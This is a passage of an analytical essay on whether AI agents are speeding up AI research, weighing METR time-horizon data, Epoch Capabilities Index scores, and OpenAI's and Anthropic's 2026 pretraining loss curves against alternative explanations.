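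Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough for acceleration to sustain itself, but that efficiency is at the borderline. Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of simulations, and uncertainty about the pace of efficiency gains explained 45% of the uncertainty in the result. Tadepalli leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, and including them would lower the 49% figure.

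### Why an acceleration could run out

Agents that do research without human help can still run into diminishing returns. Cunningham and Shetty suggest that a new model quickly finds the improvements within its ability, after which running it longer or adding more copies achieves little. In this account, one agent might achieve as much as one person, but two agents would achieve less than two people. They loosely estimated that agents in March 2026 could advance an optimization problem by the equivalent of about a month of professional work before getting stuck.

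A company in this position would use agents first and then return to human researchers until a better model arrived. Each new model would bring a jump in efficiency, but not a lasting increase in the pace of progress. Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment in May fits this account, since its agents needed new records set by humans to keep improving.

If new models arrive every few months, though, the jumps could merge into steady, faster progress. People's discoveries also let the agents make new improvements. And the argument holds only if people can do valuable research that agents can't, so it would no longer apply to AI systems that could do everything a human researcher does.

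An acceleration could also fade because AI speeds up only some parts of development, so the other parts limit the total gain (Amdahl's law). Some algorithms can also be improved only so far. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", and AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making finished models run faster.

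Some algorithms also help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this makes a self-sustaining acceleration less likely. Past estimates of algorithmic progress come from years when training runs were growing quickly, so part of the measured gain may have come from that growth. With a fixed number of chips, AI researchers would not get that part of the gain. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises the related problem that researchers with small experiment budgets may have trouble finding ideas that only help at large scale.

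Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs grow much less over a few months than over several years, so less of the measured gain would come from their growth. But this is a guess about what companies do, and Davidson asks them to publish the data. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found so many large-scale methods because companies kept building larger models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that don't need more chips.

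Better AI models also bring in revenue and investment, which a company can spend on more computing power and data. This loop doesn't count towards a software-only acceleration, and it takes longer because someone has to make the chips and build the data centres. But it means a shortage of computing power could slow an acceleration without ending it.

### Patel's change of mind

Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

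The main reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2024, models struggled with high school competition problems. By autumn 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. Patel accepts that AI has not shown it can ask profound new questions, but points out that it solved the problem anyway.

Patel thinks this ability is even more valuable in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, so settling a long list of minor conjectures has limited value to them. AI companies mainly want methods that work, and will use ones they can't fully explain. They also have measures of success, such as how well a model predicts unseen text. AI researchers could therefore make a great deal of progress by persistently trying and combining existing ideas. Patel notes that researchers knew about attention,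 the central mechanism of the transformer, before the 2017 transformer paper.

One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work is choosing a good measure and building the data needed to improve on it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that data matters a lot. A study Patel commissioned found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining between 2019 and 2026 than better network designs did. But most of the data improvements came from better filtering and better synthetic data, which machine learning researchers can produce without being experts in other subjects. So AI that could do their work could also improve the data.

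This is a good argument that AI could greatly increase researcher uplift, but it is weaker support for a large overall research speedup, because testing a training method takes far more compute than checking a proof. Patel's forecast depends on AI being good at getting more from each experiment, as well as at thinking of more things to try.

### Erdil's doubts

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced that better AI could make up for fixed resources. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil describes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems get so much better at using a fixed pool of compute and roughly fixed data that the feedback continues through many orders of magnitude. This might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident that this will happen, and gives it a 10% to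 20% chance over the next three years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the chance above 50%. He expects companies to automate AI research fully in 2027, or perhaps a year or two later. He thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot, which would quickly remove weaknesses such as AI needing far more data than people do. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different, and that either is high enough to justify a serious plan.

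Forecasters were more doubtful in the summer of 2025. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked about a threefold increase in the pace of AI progress. The median expert gave such an increase a 20% chance by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate predictions) gave it 8%. These forecasts came before agents did most of the coding at Anthropic and before the mathematical results that changed Patel's mind.

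Newer evidence from inside Anthropic supports the case for further acceleration in the short term. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's November assessment found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how much spare compute METR thought researchers had. A year without a bottleneck would also be compatible with Erdil's view, since a feedback loop can speed up progress for a year and still run out long before producing a decade's worth of progress.

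## Have AI capabilities improved faster, and is AI the cause?

If AI is speeding up research inside AI companies, their models should be improving faster than before. On most broad measures, progress did speed up in 2024. But AI agents did hardly any research then, so the case that AI is the cause depends on whether progress sped up again after agents became useful.

### How fast the time horizon has grown

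METR estimates a model's time horizon from more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, most of which skilled people have completed while being timed. The model attempts each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The 50% horizon is not a sharp boundary. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

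From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the trend with more long tasks and found that recent models had improved considerably faster.

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 and 2025 | About 4 months | 8-fold |
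| 2025 only | About 3 months | 16-fold |

The shorter periods contain few models, so the last row is much less certain than the first. Using METR's older tasks, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The exact figures differ, but both sets of tasks show faster growth.

This finding does not depend much on how accurately METR timed people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that very few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every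 model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested. Those tasks would then look too short, and the newest models would look less capable than they are.

### Why the newest models are off the scale

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded task set as nearly saturated. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the set's 31 long tasks and had to estimate the times for the rest.

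The time horizon became least informative just when a second acceleration might have begun. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. If we take those five hours as exact, the interval allows anything from almost no progress to a doubling every three weeks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

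### Late-2026 models on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is less affected by this problem because it includes harder benchmarks, which can still separate models that get nearly everything right on the easy ones. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on November 11 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that record a few days later.

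GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on this scale. At 14 points a year, the best model of November 2026 would have scored about 167.5. Fable 5.2 scores 6.5 points higher, a lead of five to six months.

This apparent second acceleration depends on the starting point. Scores rose by about 19 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, only slightly faster than the almost 18 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024, with a score of 130) to GPT-5. That earlier period includes a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, whereas the 14-point trend mostly describes the steadier progress afterwards.

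Scores can also change between publications. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, three points below the figure Epoch AI used in November. Three points is about two and a half months of progress at the trend rate, so small differences between scores from different dates mean little.

Equal steps on the ECI may not be equal steps in ability, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that every other measure of AI capability has the same problem. If models' time horizons go from one hour to two, four and then eight, progress is speeding up when measured in hours but steady when measured in doublings, and neither unit is the correct one. A break in a trend is more convincing when it appears on several measures built in different ways.

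### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for such a break in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, which tests how well models write machine learning code for unusual problems.

Epoch AI compared eight descriptions of each trend. One was a single straight line, meaning a constant pace. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. A third allowed the line to bend at a date estimated from the data. The other five were curves that keep getting steeper, including a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

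A flexible curve can match past data closely by following random bumps, so Epoch AI judged each description by how well it predicted later models that were not used to fit it. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted all eight descriptions to data up to June 2024, measured their errors over the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the process. It also prepared the data in four ways, since a company that releases models more often can seem to be progressing faster. Finally, it left out individual models or short periods to see whether the ranking of the descriptions changed.

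On the three measures other than WeirdML, a single straight line predicted less accurately than descriptions in which progress recently sped up. The two-line description did best across all three. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. However, several steepening curves also did well on individual measures, so the test does not establish whether the new pace was constant or still rising.

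WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. The WeirdML data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change. Still, the result makes it harder to treat the other three measures as evidence about AI research, because writing machine learning code is a large part of that research.

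### The timing objection

The acceleration of 2024 came too early to be good evidence that AI has begun to improve itself, though it is sometimes used that way. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, and the amount of code its engineers merged had been flat until the end of 2024. In METR's trial in the first half of 2025, experienced developers were slower with AI. Researchers did have chatbots and autocomplete in 2024, but under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of progress would have required a researcher uplift of about 3.5, and nothing suggests that those tools provided nearly that much.

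The new methods introduced with reasoning models are a much better explanation, though they came too close together for Epoch AI to tell how much each contributed.

This history also weakens the argument that a later acceleration must be due to AI. If researchers nearly doubled the pace of improvement in 2024 by finding better ways to train and run models, they could do something similar again. But the timing no longer rules out AI as a cause. By the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's engineers were merging 2.5 times as much code as before, so AI agents could plausibly have affected the models of 2026.

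### Was there a second acceleration in 2026?

Mythos Preview first raised the possibility that spring. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Yet when outsiders converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, the model was roughly on the industry-wide trend. These results are compatible because Anthropic had been behind on the index, and a jump could bring it level with the best models elsewhere without moving the frontier unusually fast.

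Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend, and Fable 5.2 was. METR also found that, within Anthropic, models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

Revenue may measure AI progress better than benchmarks do, because it depends on whether customers find the models worth paying for. The combined revenue of the frontier companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and Todd put the annualized rate for early 2026 at eightfold. But much of this acceleration can occur without any one company growing faster than before. Suppose one company earns $100 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, because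 the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been roughly tripling each year, and Anthropic's had been growing roughly tenfold.

On November 20, METR published an update that addressed the shortage of hard tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Exponential growth means a constant doubling time, so this fits a continuation of the fast trend better than a new acceleration. However, the lengths of the added tasks are estimates, and errors that vary between tasks could hide a change in pace.

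The evidence for a second acceleration is suggestive but much weaker than for the first. It rests mainly on a few recent models and one company's internal index.

### Larger training runs

A company can produce an unusually good model by spending more than usual on training. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, and Todd takes this as a sign that the model was about five times as large.

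Doubling the computing power used in training should add about 4.5 points to the ECI, about as much as doubling algorithmic efficiency. A fivefold increase would then add about 10 points, or nine months of progress at the trend rate. That is more than enough to explain Mythos Preview's jump on Anthropic's index. But price is a poor guide to a model's size, and a larger model doesn't always use proportionally more computing power in training.

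By the same calculation, an even smaller jump in training size could explain Fable 5.2's lead. A training run about 2.7 times as large as the trend would predict could account for all 6.5 points. If that is the explanation, the lead will shrink unless Anthropic keeps increasing the size of its training runs faster than before.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Reinforcement learning can also give a temporary boost, because companies began with very little of it. Suppose it uses 1% of the computing power needed to train a model. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total by only 9%. The next tenfold increase raises the total by 83%, and the one after that makes it five and a half times as large, so a company can't repeat these gains for long.

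This reasoning led some observers to expect slower progress in 2026 or 2027. The late-2026 ECI scores show no slowdown so far. Either reinforcement learning still had room to grow, or another source of progress compensated for its limits. That source could be better pretraining, since OpenAI's pretraining loss fell unusually fast in 2026.

Companies can also raise scores by giving models more computing power for each problem, so that the models can try more approaches and check their work. This really does improve what a model can do, but each successful answer may cost more. WeirdML allows only five attempts, which restricts one way of using extra computing power and may partly explain why its trend stayed straight.

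### Training for what benchmarks measure

The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's test concentrate on mathematics and programming. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers, and AI companies have targeted both for improvement. Progress in other fields may have been slower.

Even within these fields, models have different strengths. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics part of the ECI and 164 on the software part. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall but higher on software, at 167. A rise in the combined score could therefore come mostly from mathematics and be weak evidence of how useful a model is to an AI researcher.

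METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the evaluations and considered none of them useful. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this failure is directly relevant to whether models can speed it up. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told reporters that he was not surprised models fell short on open-ended tasks.

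Tests on everyday work give a similar impression. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Naam's comparison also shows a gap between benchmarks and companies' internal records for Google, as well as OpenAI. His figures imply an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google, compared with about 12 at OpenAI, although impossible requests may again explain part of the gap.

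Benchmark targeting can't explain all of the improvement, though. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so nobody could have trained a model on the answers. Models have improved enormously at work that a computer can check, but the results on judgement tasks give reason to doubt that they have improved as fast at everything else.

### How much could AI help explain?

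AI probably explains little of any speed-up in progress with Mythos Preview. Under Greenblatt's formula, Anthropic would need a researcher uplift of about 7.4 times to make progress three times as fast. Staff reported an uplift of 2 times from Opus 4.6, one of the models available before Mythos Preview. They reported about 4 times from Mythos Preview itself, but that model could hardly have helped to create the advances behind its own training. Todd thinks even these lower figures are too high and puts the likely effect on overall progress at about 1.2 times.

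Anthropic reached the same conclusion by interviewing the people responsible for the gains it could identify. Its system card for Mythos Preview attributes those gains to human research. Anthropic did not publish the details, so outsiders can't check this, but a company that wanted to advertise its agents would have had reason to credit them instead.

The argument is weaker for the models of late 2026, whose developers had much better agents for months. Since GPT-5, the best ECI score has risen at about 1.4 times the trend rate. A speedup of that size would require a researcher uplift of only about 1.8, well within the range of published estimates. OpenAI's staff also credited Codex with helping to find pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

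AI help could therefore explain the recent lead, but so could a training run 2.7 times as large as expected, and the scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Companies could narrow this down by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model. If Fable 5.2 used no more than the trend would predict, better methods or data would have to explain its lead, and Anthropic's research records could then show how much its agents had contributed to those improvements.

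## What does the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 show?

Benchmark scores reflect every stage of a model's training, so they can't show which stage improved. Pretraining loss reflects only the first stage, but companies rarely share it. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress at predicting text is key to understanding progress in AI as a whole. OpenAI's loss hardly moved from 2023 to late 2025, then fell steeply in 2026, while its researchers were handing more of their work to AI agents. But several things other than the use of agents could have caused the fall.

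### What log-perplexity measures

A base model gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these probabilities into a score called log-perplexity. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over all tokens in a text. A model that was certain of every correct token would score 0, and one that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69.

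By this definition, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.76 means about 47%. The gain is larger than it sounds, because even a weak model can predict many tokens in a program, such as a closing bracket. Further improvement has to come from harder tokens, some of which depend on what the program is meant to do.

Loss usually falls in a regular way as companies use more computing power to train a model. A simple version of this scaling law is

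loss = E + A / C^α

where C is training compute and E is a floor set by the part of the text that nobody could predict. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. Because α is small, it takes a lot of compute to lower the loss slightly, and each further drop of the same size takes a larger multiple. The table shows this for two made-up sets of constants, since OpenAI has not published its own.

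| Fall in loss | Compute needed with no floor (α = 0.05) | Compute needed with a floor of 0.5 (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 0.9 | 8 times as much | 9 times as much |
| 0.9 to 0.8 | 11 times as much | 18 times as much |
| 0.8 to 0.7 | 14 times as much | 58 times as much |

If a company multiplied its training compute by the same factor every year and changed nothing else, its loss would fall by less each year. In 2026, OpenAI's loss instead fell by more than it had the year before. Either its training compute grew unusually fast, its methods or data improved unusually fast, or the measurement is misleading.

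### OpenAI's record and METR's two lines

OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. The table gives seven of the results, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Date | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 |
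| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

Two days after OpenAI published the data, METR fitted two straight lines to it, leaving out the unreleased model. The lines meet in February 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and 0.156 per year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

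The factor of seven is uncertain, partly because the earlier rate is close to zero. The later rate would be four times as fast if loss had been falling by 0.039 a year before 2026, and ten times as fast if it had been falling by 0.016 a year. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend.

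The steep line also depends on six models at most, because at least seven of the 13 came out before the break. Some of the 13 may not be separate pretraining efforts. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, and o3's is only 0.002 lower, which suggests that OpenAI built o1 and o3 from the same base model as GPT-4o or a very similar one.

A straight line also fits the years before 2026 poorly. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then changed little for almost three years, until GPT-5.2. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 shows that loss can fall sharply between two generations of models without help from AI agents.

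The flat stretch also partly reflects which models OpenAI chose to release. OpenAI could already train a better base model in early 2025, the unusually large GPT-4.5, but it then released models with a higher loss, such as o3. The acceleration remains if we leave out the weaker models and compare only GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, each of which had the lowest loss in the table when it was released. Loss fell by about 0.018 a year between the first two and 0.066 a year between the last two, which is almost four times as fast.

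### Could the measurement be misleading?

The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. A small sample may not represent code in general, let alone other kinds of text.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected its loss figures for the change. If the new tokens were longer on average, each would be harder to predict, and GPT-4o would look worse than it was. This could explain part of the flat stretch, but it could explain the fall in 2026 only if OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

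Training data also affects the loss. A company that trains on more code will probably get a lower loss on code, even if the model gets no better at predicting novels or medical papers. OpenAI's own code is an even narrower test than code in general. If AI agents wrote some of the sample, newer models trained on similar AI-written code might predict it better for that reason alone. Loss figures for several kinds of text, all written by people, would show whether these effects matter.

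The way a company ends pretraining may also affect the loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that a developer could change how it lowers the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) near the end of a run. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks this could make the loss look worse without making the finished model worse. Kaplan worries that companies might do this to stay within a limit on loss. But if a company made the same change for ordinary engineering reasons in 2024 or 2025, it could have hidden some earlier progress.

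Despite these problems, at least part of the fall is probably real. OpenAI reports that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, which suggests that its base models became much stronger. The exact size of the acceleration is less certain.

### Two years of research at once

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks publicly known events largely explain the fall. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its researchers kept finding improvements, but the company couldn't get the full benefit until it fixed the problem. It then applied the improvements together and used the computing power it had built up for a series of larger training runs.

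Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw dates Spud to about March 2026, around the break in METR's trend, and estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra followed five to six months later. Outside estimates put a company's largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time for another one between the two models.

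A backlog of research results can look like an acceleration. Suppose a company's research would normally lower its loss by 0.05 a year, but a training problem prevents it from using any results for two years. In the third year it fixes the problem and applies all three years of work, so its loss falls by 0.15. The published trend goes from zero to 0.15 a year, even though the research never sped up. OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the fall averages only 0.04 a year.

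The scaling law gives a rough idea of whether a backlog of improvements could be large enough to explain the fall. With the constants in the earlier table, lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.761 would take about 30 to 70 times as much training compute, or an equivalent improvement in methods. Algorithmic efficiency has been growing about threefold a year, the figure that Cunningham and colleagues use, so two years of saved-up improvements would be equivalent to nine times as much compute. Training runs that used three to eight times as much compute would make up the rest. The constants are made up, but the calculation shows that gw's account doesn't need an implausible amount of computing power.

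The timing also supports this explanation for the start of the fall. OpenAI must have decided how to pretrain its early 2026 models some time before releasing them. Even in March 2026, its agents finished only 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Agents like these seem unlikely to have even doubled the pace of pretraining research, let alone multiplied it by seven.

The backlog explanation is less certain for the later part of the fall. gw calls this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat" and does not claim that it is definitely true. Brockman's remark was about Spud, but OpenAI staff said that Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. A backlog could have started the fall, and AI could have helped prolong it. gw criticizes METR for leaving the backlog explanation out of its analysis. This seems fair, since a reader who sees only the two lines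 could easily conclude that research itself had become seven times as fast.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also seems to expect AI's largest effect to come later. He wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, takes him to mean that AI would contribute to those advances. If Pachocki thought such an avalanche had already caused the 2026 fall in loss, he would have had little reason to describe it as a possibility for the following year.

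### Anthropic's curve

On December 4, Anthropic published its own losses. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents this as a response in kind to Pachocki. The figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's because Anthropic used different data. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. Three unreleased models had losses of 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November.

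The table shows how fast loss fell over four periods, calculated from the figures in 机器之心.

| Period | Models compared | Fall in loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2025 | Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.018 |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Mythos Preview | 0.025 |
| April to autumn 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.022 to 0.031 |
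| August to November 2026 | First and last unreleased models | 0.052 |

Among released models, loss fell about 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast in 2026 as in 2023 and 2024. The range reflects differing reports of when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The lower figure assumes November and the higher one September. Loss fell much faster among the unreleased models, but they span only three months. Comparing a released model with an unreleased one would exaggerate the rate of improvement, because a released model may have finished pretraining months before its release. For example, the unreleased August model already had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2.

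METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR suggests that part of the difference comes from earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. This fits gw's account well, because a company with no backlog should show a smaller jump. Anthropic's own agents were doing a large share of its work by 2026, so if agents had made pretraining research several times as fast at both companies, Anthropic's released models should show a clearer break than they do. The unreleased models could still be the beginning of such a break.

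Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). 机器之心 adds that these include models that advanced the frontier, and that many used far less. Kaplan says that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capability over the past few years.

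This makes it less likely that Anthropic got its gains simply by building enormous models. But training compute may still have grown, because a run can be five times as large as the previous one and stay below 10²⁶. Even if better algorithms explain most of the gain, people, not AI, may have found them.

### Why capability scores did not jump

In a note of December 5, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich report that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows a break in trend when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall sharply. If OpenAI's base models did begin to improve about seven times as fast at that time, we might expect its finished models to show such a break.

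They suggest that models differ in the strength of the base model, which log-perplexity measures, and in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to work through a problem before answering. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so a model can score higher by using them better even if its base model has hardly changed. METR describes this as a possible explanation, and Techkoll points out that such notes receive less review than METR's full reports.

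OpenAI's models fit the suggestion. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149, although their losses are almost the same. That gain of 22 points in 11 months came mostly from reinforcement learning. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141, but the score rose more slowly, by about 27 points in 19 months.

GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores only 137. Scores can also rise while loss stays about the same. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

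So progress could look steady overall while its source changes. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI gained mainly from teaching models to reason at length. In 2026, it may have gained less from that and more from pretraining. If METR's suggestion is right, a capability index that allowed only short answers should show a clear break in 2026. OpenAI has found that models can complete more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, which gives this prediction some support.

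Whatever the explanation, loss falling seven times faster does not mean that research as a whole sped up sevenfold, and the broad indices limit how large the overall speedup can have been. Researchers have no agreed way to convert a fall in loss into a gain in capability, and the relationship evidently changes with what companies do after pretraining.

### Better data or better models?

Loss can fall because of better data or because of better network designs and training procedures, and AI may not help equally with each. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure the two contributions separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained small models using combinations of the two, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text.

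They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because they could not compare them by loss: a model has an advantage when tested on text similar to its training data. Better data cut the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, and data accounts for about two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. The gains were mostly independent, so a newer recipe helped about as much with old text as with new.

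These results may not hold for frontier models. The largest experiments used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ that Anthropic mentioned. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity and gain a lot from carefully chosen text, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many improvements in model design also matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible, a benefit that experiments with small models barely measure.

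Still, the results raise the possibility that part of the 2026 fall in OpenAI's loss came from better text, and data work seems well suited to agents. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many improvements to data by training models on different datasets and seeing which model performs best.

AI can also improve training data without doing any research, by writing synthetic text or filtering web pages. If that data lowers a later model's loss, AI has contributed to AI progress, but surveys of researchers' productivity and records of agents' tasks could easily omit this contribution. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and OpenAI has not said how much of its 2026 gain came from it.

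### What would separate the explanations

OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing the training compute behind each point. Raschka would like to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lie on the curve that earlier models followed, larger training runs would explain the fall. If their loss is much lower than that curve predicts for their compute, OpenAI must have improved its methods or data.

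A dated list of those improvements would then help to show whether the gains came from a backlog of ideas or from faster research. For each major change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI could report when someone first found it, what agents contributed, and how much it lowered the loss, which it could estimate by retraining small models without the change. If most of the gain came from ideas already tested by mid-2025, gw would be largely right. If most came from ideas found in 2026, especially ones that agents proposed or that took hundreds of agent-run experiments to find, the case that AI sped up the research would be much stronger.

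Even then, OpenAI would have to ask how soon people would have found the same ideas without agents.

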